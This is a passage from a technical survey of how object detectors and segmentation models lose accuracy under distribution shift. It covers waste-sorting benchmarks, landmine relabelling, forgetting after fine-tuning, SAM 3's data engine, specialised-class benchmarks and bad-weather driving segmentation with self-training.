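| WaRP-D, finding waste | 0.732 | 0.105 | 14% |
| SortWaste, naming materials | 0.530 | 0.304 | 57% |
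| SortWaste, finding waste | 0.858 | 0.696 | 81% |

The detector kept 15% of its score (0.086 / 0.564) when naming materials in WaRP-D, and 81% (0.696 / 0.858) when only finding waste in SortWaste. These results differ in both dataset and task, but the dataset matters more. Having to name materials reduced the share kept on SortWaste from 81% to 57%, but the detector did just as badly on WaRP-D without having to name them.

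The shortage of labelled glass in the training data probably explains a little of the WaRP-D result. Neither SortWaste nor ZeroWaste-f has a glass class, so the detector could learn to recognise glass only from TACO's litter photographs. Only about one object in twenty in WaRP is glass, but mAP gives glass the same weight as plastic. This cannot explain the collapse in the first task, where glass is just labelled as waste.

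### Disagreement over what counts as waste

These datasets differ in which objects are labelled. Yudin and colleagues chose 28 kinds of recyclable packaging, 17 of them plastic bottles, and similar material in the background can remain unlabelled. On the Massachusetts line, workers remove everything except paper, so Bashkirova and colleagues treated paper as background, although a newspaper lying in a street would be litter. In SortWaste and TACO, the aim was to label every piece of waste in the picture.

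Suppose a belt carries ten pieces of waste and the dataset's labelling rule covers only two of them. A detector that finds all ten, with perfect boxes, is scored as making two correct detections and eight false ones. If the two labelled items fall at random in its confidence ranking, its precision stays around 0.2 across many such images, and so does its AP. That AP would make the detector look poor even though it found every item.

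WaRP-D shows signs of incomplete labelling. Detectors usually miss more objects in crowded pictures, as they did on the other five datasets, but on WaRP-D the best detector found 95% of the labelled objects in the pictures with the most labels and only 74% in those with the fewest. Bekhouche and colleagues explain that the pictures with few labels often show a bin full of similar material in which only two or three items are labelled.

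The labelling rules can also be hard to apply. Cardboard and brown paper look alike on the Massachusetts belt, but only cardboard gets a label. Bashkirova and colleagues found that trained annotators marked 72% of the cardboard pixels. Across all classes, annotators agreed 84% of the time before an expert reviewed their work and more than 94% afterwards.

To measure how much labels alone can change a score, researchers have to change the labels while keeping the pictures and predictions fixed. Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) did this in *SULAND_v2*, using a dataset of replica and inert landmines lying on the ground. The dataset has two types of mine, with training pictures from Italy and test pictures from both Italy and the United States. They found many missing, misplaced and false boxes, so they relabelled all 33,771 images. Five detectors trained on the new labels averaged 0.875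 on the Italian test pictures when scored against the new labels, but the same predictions averaged 0.430 when scored against the old ones.

The original American labels also had the numbers for the two mine types swapped. Correcting this raised the average score of five older detectors on the American pictures from 0.101 to 0.350, so a clerical error had caused a 25-point drop that looked like distribution shift. The waste datasets differ mostly by choice rather than by mistake, so the effect there may be smaller or larger, but a low score in a new place is not enough to show that a detector failed to see the objects.

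Labels don't explain the whole drop in scores on WaRP-D either. After training on the same five datasets, YOLO26-s scored 0.105 at finding waste there, while Faster R-CNN scored 0.342. Both had the same labels, so real changes in the images probably caused much of YOLO26-s's shortfall.

There were many such changes. Inácio and colleagues used a smartphone on a tripod and the plant's own lighting, while Bashkirova and colleagues used sports cameras and portable lamps, then removed motion blur with software. The waste differed too. In Portugal, magnets had removed most of the metal before the belt reached the camera, and moisture had broken up much of the cardboard. Metal made up less than 2% of the labelled objects, and YOLO26-s detected only 12% of it even after training on images from that plant. A plant without magnets would have more metal, which is the label shift described earlier. Bashkirova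 and colleagues add that the waste also looks different from season to season.

WasteBench does not separate the visual causes from the labelling ones. An engineer at a new plant can start by checking a sample of the detector's supposed false alarms. If many of them are real waste that nobody labelled, the labelling rule is the first thing to fix.

### Remedies that need no local labels

The easiest remedy is to train on data from several other plants and scenes instead of one. This raised YOLO26-s's average score for finding waste on an unseen dataset from 0.173 to 0.368. RF-DETR-small improved less, from 0.370 to 0.453, but with one training dataset it already matched YOLO26-s with five. Pooling datasets raised YOLO26-s's score for identifying materials only from 0.076 to 0.128, which is far too low for a sorting line.

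Another option is an open-vocabulary detector. The best one tested was OWLv2-Base, which learned from images paired with text. Given prompts such as "trash", "plastic bottle" and "cardboard box", it averaged 0.424 at finding waste, better than the pooled YOLO26-s and slightly worse than the pooled RF-DETR-small. It scored 0.685 on drone pictures, about the same as a YOLO26-s trained on them, but only 0.179 on ZeroWaste-f. Bekhouche and colleagues suggest that "trash" describes a lone bottle on grass well but is a poor description on a belt where everything is trash, though they did not test this.

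Prompt wording matters a great deal for some models. YOLOE, an open-vocabulary relative of YOLO26-s, averaged 0.005 with the benchmark's own class names as prompts and 0.070 with concrete nouns. The researchers chose the nouns after looking at some of the test images, so an operator with a new kind of waste might do a little worse than these figures.

OWLv2-Base is also slow. On the same data-centre GPU, it took 277 milliseconds per image, 24 times as long as YOLO26-s, which took 11.5 milliseconds. RF-DETR-small took 17 milliseconds. On a belt moving at one metre per second, an object travels 28 centimetres while OWLv2-Base processes an image and about one centimetre while YOLO26-s does. OWLv2-Base could still work if the camera sees a longer stretch of belt, but most objects would then appear in only a few processed images. The main reason to choose it for a conveyor is that it needs no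 labelled images of waste.

Bekhouche and colleagues also tried two vision-language models, which wrote the box coordinates as text. These models give no confidence scores, so the comparison used F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high. The better of the two scored 0.249 at finding waste, compared with 0.452 for OWLv2-Base. Both vision-language models were small, so the results are weak evidence of how well the largest ones now available would do.

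### What a hundred local images buy

Labelling some images from the new plant worked better than either remedy. The table shows what share of YOLO26-s's in-domain score each model reached, on average, after fine-tuning. The labelling times assume six minutes per image, the average Inácio and colleagues report for drawing boxes on images of their crowded belt.

| Model before fine-tuning | Task | 10 images | 50 images | 100 images |
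|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26-s trained on the other waste datasets | Finding waste | 66% | 80% | 85% |
| YOLO26-s trained on COCO | Finding waste | 68% | 87% | 93% |
| YOLOE | Finding waste | 72% | 83% | 90% |
| YOLO26-s trained on the other waste datasets | Naming materials | 43% | 68% | 78% |
| YOLO26-s trained on COCO | Naming materials | 23% | 64% | 77% |
| YOLOE | Naming materials | 48% | 69% | 81% |
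| Labelling time | Either | 1 hour | 5 hours | 10 hours |

Ten hours is far less than the 370 hours it would take to label the full SortWaste training set of 3,705 images at the same rate. If the robot needs outlines instead of boxes, labelling takes about twice as long. Bashkirova and colleagues estimate that drawing and reviewing outlines takes 12.5 minutes per image, or about 21 hours for a hundred images.

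These results required more labelled images than those used for training. To decide when to stop training and which settings to keep, Bekhouche and colleagues used each dataset's full set of validation images, which are labelled but kept out of training. These sets ranged from 94 to 780 images. Labelling the 780 for SortWaste would add 78 hours to the ten. A plant with only a hundred labelled images would have to make these choices with fewer validation images, and might recover less.

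Individual results also varied widely around these averages. On SortWaste materials, training on a hundred images raised the score of the detector already trained on other waste from 0.304 to 0.611. That is higher than the 0.530 from the full training set, although the researchers had not tuned the learning rate for the full run. On WaRP-D materials, the same training raised the score from 0.086 to 0.272, less than half the in-domain score of 0.564.

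Earlier training on other waste datasets could hurt performance. With ten WaRP-D images, the detector trained on those datasets scored 0.161 at finding waste, while the one trained only on COCO's everyday photographs scored 0.258. On SortWaste, the detector trained on other waste did better, scoring 0.825 against 0.781. A likely reason for the WaRP-D result is that this detector had learned to report objects that WaRP-D leaves unlabelled, and ten images were too few to correct that. If so, local images help partly by showing which objects should be picked at that plant.

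It is unclear how long the benefit lasts. All the SortWaste pictures come from 18 minutes of video, so the training and test images show much the same waste under the same light. Inácio and colleagues warn that waste varies with the season and with local habits. A hundred images taken in one afternoon may therefore not be enough by the following winter.

### The best detector at home may not be the best abroad

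Test results from the old site can also badly mislead an operator choosing which detector to fine-tune, as the landmine study shows. Lekhak and colleagues trained 35 versions of nine detector families on the Italian pictures with the corrected labels. YOLOv12-S came first on the Italian test set with 0.908, but 15th on the American pictures with 0.470. The best model on the American pictures was RF-DETR-L, which scored 0.799 there after coming 18th in Italy with 0.880. The Italian scores all lay between 0.755 and 0.908, a range too narrow for the straight-line pattern described earlier to identify the best model.

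Model size did not explain the new ranking, since larger versions of the same detector often did no better than smaller ones. Two versions of Faster R-CNN, a design from 2015, scored 0.723 and 0.746 on the American pictures, ahead of every YOLO model. RF-DETR also kept the most accuracy in WasteBench, so its advantage is not limited to landmine detection. Its DINOv2 pre-training may be the reason, but this can't be confirmed from either study because the detectors differ in too many other ways.

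The more robust detectors were slower. RF-DETR-L processed 22 images per second and YOLOv12-S about 400. In mine detection, missed objects matter most. With confidence cut-offs chosen on Italian pictures, YOLOv12-S found 40% of the American mines and RF-DETR-L 68%. Lekhak and colleagues regard such detectors as an aid to surveying, not as a basis for declaring land safe. A waste plant could set aside some of the images it labels for fine-tuning and use them to compare several detectors.

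### What the detector forgets

Fine-tuning can also damage a detector in ways that won't show up in tests on the new plant's own images. In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OWLv2 on 185 pictures of tabletop objects in 22 classes. Its score on those classes rose from 0.638 to 0.798, but its average precision on 21,861 objects from other classes, in COCO photographs, fell from 0.556 to 0.072.

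A low AP can mean that a detector fails to box an object or that it boxes the object but gives it the wrong name. To tell these apart, Bui and colleagues ignored the names and measured the share of objects that at least one of the detector's top 300 boxes matched with an IoU of 0.5 or more. This share fell from 98% to 78%. The detector had mostly lost the ability to name objects correctly, but it could still box most of them. Its boxes had also become looser. At an IoU of 0.7, the share fell from 90% to 38%, which matters if an arm has to grasp or avoid the object.

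The same measure fell for all four detectors compared in detail. The loss came only from classes that the original models had learned to detect. In the three detectors tested on other classes, coverage rose slightly.

Bashkirova and colleagues mention knives and medical needles among the dangers of manual sorting. A detector fine-tuned only on bottles and cans might no longer detect a knife that the original model would have found. If the plant's labels leave out knives, missing them cannot lower the detector's test score. Bui and colleagues did not test waste, but an engineer can check for this kind of loss by running the detector on COCO before and after fine-tuning.

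Freezing part of the network during fine-tuning is a common precaution that sometimes works. When Bui and colleagues trained only two of OWLv2's vision layers, it still covered 98% of the objects. But for Faster R-CNN on pictures of car parts and damage, freezing the main image-processing layers and training the region proposer did more harm than training the whole network.

A more dependable repair was to blend the old model with the new one. Each of the network's internal numbers becomes

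0.25 × original value + 0.75 × fine-tuned value,

apart from those in layers that had to change shape for the new classes. This takes no further training. It recovered some of the lost coverage in all six combinations of three detectors and two tasks, and cost at most 0.025 of mAP on the new task. OWLv2, which had lost the most on the tabletop task, was not among the three. The proportion also needs care. For one detector, YOLOX, a quarter of the original left the tabletop score almost unchanged at 0.80, but half reduced it to 0.67.

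## Segmentation: what SAM 3 gained from four million labelled concepts

Fine-tuning made OWLv2 better at naming 22 kinds of tabletop object but much worse at naming others. Users would need less fine-tuning if one model already recognised almost everything they might ask for. Meta tried to build such a model with Segment Anything Model 3 (SAM 3), released in November 2025. A user types a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus", and SAM 3 outlines every matching object in a picture or short video.

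The first two Segment Anything models outlined whatever object a user clicked on, without naming it. In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) credit this for the earlier models' success on many kinds of unfamiliar image. A model can often find an object's edge without knowing what the object is, but matching objects to names is harder to carry over to new settings.

### From a noun phrase to outlines

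SAM 3 starts with two encoders, one for the picture and one for the phrase. Each is a network that turns its input into lists of numbers called features. Meta first trained the pair on 5.4 billion pictures with accompanying text, so that a picture and its text would get similar features. This stage needs no outlines, so it can teach the model roughly what a teapot looks like before anyone has outlined one.

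A third network combines the two sets of features and passes the result to a detector with 200 object queries, each a learned list of numbers that serves as a slot for one object. Over six layers, the detector compares each query with the picture and the phrase, adjusts a bounding box for it, and scores how likely its object is to match the phrase. If the phrase is "mug" and the table holds two mugs, two queries should get high scores and the other 198 low ones. A final stage forms the masks by working out which pixels belong to each query's object.

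Locating an object mostly depends on nearby detail, while recognising it can depend on the whole scene. SAM 3 therefore calculates a separate presence score, the probability that the phrase applies to anything in the picture. The final score for each query is

P(match) = P(phrase is present) × P(match, given that the phrase is present).

If someone asks for a teapot and the table has none, the bowl may be the closest candidate, with a conditional score of 0.8. If the presence score is 0.05, the final score is 0.04, and a robot that ignores candidates that score below 0.5 will leave the bowl alone.

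Carion and colleagues also measure the two abilities separately. A localisation score compares predicted masks with true ones, using only pictures that contain what the phrase describes. The Matthews correlation coefficient rates the yes-or-no answers about whether it is present, with 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing. The main score, cgF1, is the product of the two, scaled to a maximum of 100. Only predictions with a confidence above 0.5 count, so cgF1, unlike AP, depends on a single cut-off.

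Adding the presence score raised cgF1 from 50.7 to 52.2 in a shortened training run. The score for yes-or-no answers rose from 0.77 to 0.82, but the localisation score fell from 65.4 to 63.4. Adding hard negatives to the training phrases made a much bigger difference. A hard negative names something absent from the picture that an earlier SAM 3 outlined anyway, such as "tabby cat" for a picture of a Siamese. In another shortened run, training with 30 hard negatives per picture instead of none raised cgF1 from 28.3 to 43.0. Nearly all of that gain came from the yes-or-no answers, whose score rose from 0.44 to 0.68.

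### The data engine

COCO's 2.5 million outlines took about 85,000 hours of work, and SAM 3 needed many more outlines. Carion and colleagues produced them with a data engine, a loop in which models propose labels, people and other models check them, and the checked labels train better models.

In the first phase, a captioning model described random pictures from the web, and a parser extracted noun phrases from the descriptions. An existing open-vocabulary detector drew boxes for each phrase, and SAM 2 turned the boxes into masks. One group of people then accepted or rejected each mask, and another judged whether the accepted masks covered every object that matched the phrase. Annotators clicked on any missing objects, and the original SAM drew their outlines. The completeness check guards against the problem in the WaRP-D waste dataset, where unlabelled bottles counted as background. This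 phase produced 4.3 million labelled picture-phrase pairs, which trained the first version of SAM 3.

In the second phase, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a Meta language model that also accepts images, to predict the human checkers' answers. The resulting AI verifiers did much of the checking, while people focused on repairing labels that failed the checks. SAM 3 now proposed the masks, and another model proposed hard negatives. This phase added 122 million pairs, and the researchers retrained SAM 3 six times during it.

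The AI verifiers were about as accurate as people, though even careful people often disagree about a mask. On mask quality, the AI verifier agreed with the majority answer of other annotators 77.7% of the time, and a person did so 75% of the time. On completeness, the figures were 81.1% and 81.8%.

The third phase extended the collection to 15 source datasets, including driving scenes, artworks, meals and recordings of robot arms. The researchers also searched for pictures of rare things, using a catalogue of 22.4 million concepts from Wikidata. The AI verifiers could usually judge mask quality in a new domain without further training, but they needed a few thousand human answers from that domain before they could judge completeness as well as a person could. This phase added 19.5 million pairs.

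The fourth phase covered 52,500 videos, and people checked every label. In one comparison, annotators who started from machine proposals took 40% longer than those who started without them, but found 9% more objects.

The main image dataset has 5.2 million pictures, 4 million different phrases and 52 million masks. The models then labelled another 39 million real pictures without human checks. These synthetic labels contain 38 million phrases and 1.4 billion masks. Both phrase counts treat "apple" and "red apple" as two entries, so they don't measure how many kinds of object the datasets cover.

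Carion and colleagues timed annotators on food and drink, a subject they had kept out of the models' training, to find out how much time the engine saves. The table gives the average human time per picture and phrase.

| Procedure | Phrase present | Phrase absent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person outlines everything | 236 s | 71 s | 90 s |
| A person starts from proposed masks | 205 s | 70 s | 86 s |
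| People check the proposals, then correct them | 207 s | 30 s | 50 s |
| AI verifiers check the proposals, then people correct them | 152 s | 6 s | 23 s |

The AI verifiers cut the average time per pair from 50 seconds to 23, mostly by making it faster to confirm that something is absent. The average is low because 88.5% of the pairs are negatives, but a phrase that does appear still takes a person two and a half minutes. If all 146 million pairs had taken 23 seconds each, the work would have taken about 930,000 hours, eleven times as long as COCO. The true total is probably lower, since unfamiliar food names take longer than everyday phrases. The data engine still needed human labellers, but it reduced the time per label, and Meta used the time saved to collect far more labels.

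The extra labels brought diminishing returns. A lighter version of SAM 3 scored 23.7 when trained only on existing public datasets. Adding 1% of the new labels, which were checked by humans and AI, raised the score to 34.0. Adding 10% raised it to 40.0, and adding all of them raised it to 45.5. Each tenfold increase in the new labels added about six points, similar to the pattern Udandarao and colleagues found for CLIP.

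The full model scored 54.1 on the main test that Meta built alongside the dataset, compared with 24.6 for the best version of OWLv2 and 72.8 for people. People score well below 100 because many phrases are ambiguous. Only 7% of the test's phrases were missing from the training data checked by humans and AI, so the test mainly measures performance on data similar to the training data.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar styles

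COCO-O tests how well detectors handle a change in appearance. It contains the same classes as COCO but shows them in sketches, cartoons, paintings and other unusual styles. Carion and colleagues ran SAM 3 and several open-vocabulary detectors on both datasets. The scores are box AP, averaged over ten IoU thresholds.

| Model | COCO | COCO-O |
|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 56.4 | 55.7 |
| LLMDet-L | 55.6 | 49.8 |
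| Grounding DINO-T | 45.7 | 35.3 |
| OWLv2 | 38.2 | 42.4 |
| OWLv2, blended with a fine-tuned copy | 46.1 | 23.9 |

SAM 3 scored less than one point lower on COCO-O than on COCO, while LLMDet-L, which nearly matched it on COCO, lost almost six points. SAM 3's small drop doesn't prove that style has no effect on it, because the two tests may not be equally hard. OWLv2 scored higher on COCO-O than on COCO.

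The blended OWLv2 combines the original model with a copy fine-tuned on LVIS, a dataset of everyday photographs with about 1,200 classes. It scored eight points higher than the original on COCO but more than 18 points lower on COCO-O. Blending did not prevent this drop, which resembles the forgetting that Bui and colleagues measured.

SAM 3's robustness seems to come largely from how its image encoder was pretrained, before it learned from outlined objects. Carion and colleagues trained three versions with the same text encoder and labelled data but different image encoders. The version whose encoder was pretrained on 5.4 billion pictures scored 39.6 on COCO-O, compared with 31.9 for the version with DINOv2 and 22.0 for the one with SAM 2's encoder.

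Many of those 5.4 billion pictures were probably cartoons or paintings, and the labelled data included pictures from the National Gallery of Art. COCO-O is therefore much less out-of-distribution for SAM 3 than for a detector trained on photographs.

### Specialised classes

*Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, RF100-VL, of things that web pictures seldom show. It consists of 100 detection datasets from Roboflow Universe, a site where people share datasets they have made for practical projects. The researchers started with the most popular datasets and removed those with common classes or only one main object per picture. They checked the remaining labels and redid incomplete ones. Preparing the collection, which has 164,149 pictures and 564 classes, took 1,693 hours.

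Many class names in RF100-VL mean little to an outsider. Some are medical terms such as "steatosis", and others are abbreviations such as "DIP", a finger joint. In the volleyball data, "block" is a player's action, and elsewhere "button" could mean one on a shirt or a machine. Some datasets also use X-rays or thermal images. The researchers acknowledge they could not fully verify labels in fields such as medicine.

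SAM 3 averaged only 15.2 AP when given the class names and no training examples. The table below shows its zero-shot scores by type of dataset, and its scores after fine-tuning on either ten labelled objects per class or all the training labels. The last column shows the scores of YOLOv8n, a very small closed-set detector, after training on all the labels.

| Type of dataset | SAM 3, zero-shot | SAM 3, ten-shot | SAM 3, all labels | YOLOv8n, all labels |
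|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial | 24.0 | 35.4 | 56.9 | 49.5 |
| Plants and animals | 23.9 | 39.6 | 60.1 | 53.3 |
| Sports | 15.6 | 40.3 | 61.5 | 48.8 |
| Documents | 12.9 | 35.8 | 64.2 | 56.4 |
| Industrial | 9.0 | 40.4 | 68.4 | 64.0 |
| Medical | 2.6 | 25.7 | 52.5 | 49.2 |
| Other | 17.0 | 35.0 | 63.8 | 54.3 |
| All 100 datasets | 15.2 | 36.5 | 61.6 | 54.9 |

YOLOv8n scores 37.4 on COCO after full training, compared with 56.4 for SAM 3. On RF100-VL, it scores 54.9 after full training, 18 points higher than SAM 3 given ten examples per class. A small detector is still a strong choice for someone with a fixed list of unusual objects and plenty of labels.

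SAM 3 needs fewer labels than YOLOv8n to reach a similar score. With ten examples per class, YOLOv8n reached only 20.1. It needed 10% of all the training labels to reach 38.7, slightly more than SAM 3 reached with ten examples per class. The benchmark's datasets average between five and six classes, so ten-shot training uses fewer than 60 labelled objects on average. Robicheaux and colleagues favoured large examples when choosing the ten, so a random ten might work less well.

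Ten examples per class can also produce better results than SAM 3's score suggests. In a 2025 competition on 20 of the datasets, the winning team reached 50.1 with ten examples per class, while Grounding DINO with plain fine-tuning reached 33.3. The team used a detector with extra pre-training, better-worded prompts, altered copies of the training pictures, and labels the model itself produced.

COCO-O mostly involves covariate shift. RF100-VL adds semantic shift, through classes that the model rarely or never saw in training, and concept shift, through familiar words with local meanings. SAM 3 handled covariate shift far better than the other two. But RF100-VL also has images that look unfamiliar, so the drop from 56.4 to 15.2 cannot all be due to class names.

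A third benchmark, ODinW-13, helps separate the causes. Its 13 datasets also come from Roboflow Universe, but most of their classes are common, and SAM 3 averaged 61.0 on them without any examples. It scored 61.2 on a dataset of thermal images of dogs and people, so an unusual sensor alone did not stop it from finding things with familiar names.

The industrial datasets support the same conclusion. They had the second-lowest zero-shot score but the highest score after full training, so the objects were clear enough for a model to find once it had learned what to look for. This is weaker evidence than the thermal images, because fine-tuning teaches a model both the names of objects and how a place looks.

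More web pictures can reduce semantic shift if they happen to include the missing classes. However, they cannot show what a particular plant means by "reject", because another plant may use the word for something else. The model needs some information from the plant itself, usually supplied as labelled examples, as in the move between waste-sorting plants.

Robicheaux and colleagues had GPT-4o draft labelling instructions for every dataset, corrected them by hand, and gave them to two general-purpose models. Qwen2.5-VL's score rose from 5.4 to 7.4, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 13.3 to 6.1. The researchers suspect that both models had learned to detect objects only from prompts in a rigid format. Newer models may well follow such instructions better.

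### Can AI verifiers replace local labels?

If a new site needs its own labels, a model could perhaps produce them. Engineers can then train a new model on these labels, called pseudo-labels, but the new model may learn the old one's mistakes. Carion and colleagues tested whether AI verifiers could remove enough of those mistakes.

The researchers left food and drink out of the training data for both SAM 3 and the AI verifiers, then trained SAM 3 on food and drink using three kinds of label. The first kind was unchecked pseudo-labels. Because SAM 3 could not recognise many specific foods, the researchers took pictures likely to show a given food, prompted the model with a broader term it did recognise, and attached the specific name to the resulting masks. For the second kind, the AI verifiers removed bad masks from these pseudo-labels and checked for missing objects. For the third, people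 did the checking and added masks for the missing objects.

Plain pseudo-labels helped a little. The AI-checked labels worked much better. They started slightly behind the human labels but caught up as the amount of data grew. The model trained on the AI-checked labels outperformed the combination of SAM 3 and verifiers that had made them.

This worked only when half of the training data was high-quality labels on other subjects. Without that half, all three kinds gave worse results, and the AI-checked labels fell further behind the human ones. The labels also had to cover the right subject. Training the lighter SAM 3 on a large part of the general synthetic dataset raised its score on food only from 20.5 to 30.1. Training it on the human-and-AI-checked dataset, which did include food, raised the score to 53.3.

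The experiment needed no new human labels for food, but the verifiers had already learned from about 10 million human answers on other subjects. Food was also a fairly easy test, because the pictures came from the same web collection as much of the other training data, and SAM 3 could fall back on a broader word. For an X-ray of a diseased liver, there may be no broader word to lead it to the right region. A site with unusual images should therefore have people check a sample of the pseudo-labels before it trains on them.

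### Aerial images and prompting by example

When naming an object doesn't work, a user can draw a box around one example, and SAM 3 will look for others like it in the same picture. In *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above*, Dabaja and Celik tested this in July 2026 on DIOR, a collection of satellite and aerial pictures with 20 classes such as harbours and overpasses.

On images taken from above, SAM 3 scored 11.67 mAP, averaged over ten IoU thresholds, when given only class names. It scored 67.35 when given one ground-truth box for each class in the image instead of names. Dabaja and Celik also tested OWLv2, Grounding DINO, YOLO-World and YOLOE with names alone, and SAM 3 still did best. All five models therefore have difficulty finding objects by name in these images.

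SAM 3 learns less from one example than the 56-point gap suggests. The box marks one correct object, and that object counts towards the score. DIOR pictures have only about eight objects each across all classes, so the prompt must often contain much of the answer. The box also shows that the class is present, but this seems to matter less. SAM 3 still scored 65.08 when the researchers gave it both names and boxes and asked about absent classes by name.

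Adding the name to the box made results worse for 12 of the 20 classes, but it could help when the example was ambiguous. In one picture, SAM 3 marked stretches of ordinary highway when given a box around an overpass, and found nothing when given only the word "overpass". Given both, it found the overpass.

The same study used SAM 3 to classify 10,000 whole aerial scenes into 30 classes. It classified 38.7% of them correctly, compared with 69.25% for CLIP. SAM 3 recognised 93% of car parks but no churches or schools. Dabaja and Celik suggest that it learned what churches look like from the ground, where steeples and façades are visible, whereas from above a church is mostly a rectangular roof. They did not examine the model's features to confirm this. If they are right, a change of viewpoint can prevent a model from matching a name to an object, even when the name's meaning stays the same.

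An operator could point out an unfamiliar part to a robot by drawing a box around it. But SAM 3 takes its example from the picture or video it is working on, so the operator may have to draw a new box when the job changes. Fine-tuning takes longer, but the model has to learn the class only once.

### General-purpose models in late 2026

General-purpose models that accept images can also return boxes, and they have improved quickly. When Robicheaux and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro with class names, it scored 15.5 on the 20-dataset version of their benchmark. *DetPO* (2026) reports that by March 2026 Gemini 3 Pro had reached 26.4 on the same datasets, with prompts improved by an automatic method. The method raised Qwen3-VL by 9.7 points to 21.6. Specialist detectors that received visual examples without fine-tuning reached at most 14.0.

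Scores are far higher on a different test, Roboflow's *Object Detection Benchmark* (2026, updated October 26), which measures how well general-purpose models find objects such as pills, banana trees and hot spots on solar panels. Gemini 4 Argon scored 85.1% mAP at an IoU of 0.5 when it had more time to reason, and GPT-6.1 Terra scored 84.7% with little reasoning. Neither model had task-specific training.

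These percentages cannot be compared directly with the RF100-VL scores, even though Roboflow was involved in both tests. The pictures differ, and loose boxes count as correct in the headline figure. When the score is averaged over ten IoU thresholds, as on RF100-VL, Gemini 4 Argon gets 68.2% and GPT-6.1 Terra 63.6%. Roboflow also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because it sells computer-vision tools and develops RF-DETR, which it recommends on the same page.

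Small differences in test procedure can change a model's score substantially. Robicheaux and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 33.7 on ODinW-13 when they asked about every class in a dataset, but 41.9 when they named only the classes present in each picture. The second method removes most of the model's chances to report something that isn't there. Prompt wording can also affect results, as it did for YOLOE in the waste tests of Bekhouche and colleagues.

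The new results show that general-purpose models can now find many specialised objects by name, which the 2025 results alone would not suggest. The main obstacle to using them on a robot is speed. At the settings above, GPT-6.1 Terra took 14 seconds per picture and Gemini 4 Argon took 24. An item on a belt moving at one metre per second would travel 14 metres before the faster model returned its box, but only three centimetres in the 30 milliseconds that SAM 3 takes on a data-centre GPU. Roboflow describes a fine-tuned detector as the usual choice for precise boxes around a fixed set of objects, and general-purpose models as the more flexible option.

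A slow model can still help a fast robot by labelling its training pictures in advance. *RT-DETR-World* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for a compact open-vocabulary detector. One copy of a vision-language model described each labelled object, a second copy checked the description, and a larger model settled doubtful cases. The process accepted descriptions for 85.5% of the objects from COCO and kept only the class name for the rest. The detector runs without these large models. It compares each object query with the features of a class name, which takes much less computation than combining pictures and text through many layers.

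## Driving: fog, darkness, new sensors and the Tempe crash

A car in traffic cannot wait for a slow general-purpose model, so driving systems use faster networks that engineers train in advance. Most labelled street pictures available for training show clear days. To measure the effect of bad conditions, researchers commonly train a semantic segmentation network on the clear-day pictures in Cityscapes and test it on ACDC, a collection of street pictures taken in fog, darkness, rain and snow.

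### Labelling pictures that people cannot fully see

For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) filmed drives around Switzerland and chose 4,006 pictures, about a thousand each for fog, rain, snow and darkness. They kept only stretches of video in which the condition was intense. They also drove each route on a clear day and used GPS to match every picture to a clear one of the same place.

Annotators first labelled the bad-weather picture by itself, leaving blank any pixel whose class they were unsure of. They then used the clear picture and the original video to fill in what they could and correct their mistakes. If snow hid the edge of a road, for example, the clear picture could show where it ran. Each image took 3.3 hours on average, more than twice as long as a Cityscapes image, and the whole collection took about 13,000 hours.

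The pixels whose labels changed in the second stage are ones that people could not reliably identify from the bad-weather picture. They still count in the normal mIoU score, so a model has to infer their labels from the surroundings, and a perfect score is not a realistic target. Sakaridis and colleagues used a second score that rewards low confidence on these pixels and high confidence on the rest. Over the whole test set, three networks scored worse on it with their own confidence estimates than with full confidence assigned to every pixel, so a car could not safely use those estimates to decide when to slow down.

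### From a 45-point drop to a 20-point drop

In 2021 HRNet, then one of the strongest segmentation networks, scored 80.4 mIoU on Cityscapes but only 35.3 on ACDC, and 20.6 on ACDC's night pictures. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained it on ACDC's 1,600 labelled training pictures instead, it scored 75.0 on test pictures from other places. Most of the 45-point drop therefore came from a lack of suitable training pictures. Training on both datasets gave 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC, so adding bad-weather pictures did not make the network worse on clear days.

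Results after clear-day training were also a poor guide to which network was best. Of four networks, HRNet performed best when trained on ACDC and worst when trained only on Cityscapes. Sakaridis and colleagues suspect that it had fitted Cityscapes too closely.

Networks make different errors in each condition. In snow, they confuse roads with pavements. At night, they have trouble with buildings, vegetation and sky, which are all dark. In fog, they have the most trouble with small, distant objects. A network trained and tested on fog had an IoU of 53.5 for people, compared with 78.2 for one trained and tested on snow.

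Newer models lose much less accuracy. *FRIEREN* (2025) reported a model that scored 81.86 on Cityscapes and 61.85 on ACDC without training on ACDC, a drop of 20 points. In *ICM* (September 2026), Li, Liu and colleagues reported 75.7 on the ACDC test set. Their model used ACDC's training pictures but none of the labels, and slightly beat the 2021 HRNet, which had trained on all 1,600 labelled pictures. Labelling those pictures took 3.3 hours each, or about 5,300 hours in total.

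### Self-training, and how a model can learn its own mistakes

Li and colleagues used self-training, the most common form of domain adaptation for this task. The model produces pseudo-labels for pictures from the new conditions and then learns from them. Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025), in *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, describe the simplest version:

1. Train a model on the labelled clear-day pictures.
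2. Run it on the unlabelled bad-weather pictures and record the most likely class for each pixel.
3. Train a new model on both sets, treating the recorded classes as correct.

This works if the first model's mistakes are scattered, because the new model cannot learn a rule that reproduces them. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous. If the first model labels most snow-covered pavements as road, for example, the new model trains on thousands of images in which flat white ground is labelled road, and learns that rule. It is then more confident than the first model was, so discarding uncertain pseudo-labels will not remove the error. If engineers repeat the process, the model may start labelling snowy verges as road too.

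Most current methods update the pseudo-labels throughout training, using two copies of the network. The teacher labels an unlabelled picture. The student receives an altered version of it, perhaps with some patches hidden, and has to give the teacher's answer for the whole picture. The student also keeps training on the labelled clear-day pictures, which helps to anchor the meaning of each class. After each step, the teacher moves slightly towards the student:

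new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × student.

Li and colleagues set α to 0.999, so one bad batch of pictures changes the teacher very little. The method also weights the loss on each picture by the share of pixels for which the teacher's confidence exceeds a threshold, so a picture with a 60% share counts 0.6 times as much. Neither measure can correct a mistake that the teacher makes with high confidence in many pictures.

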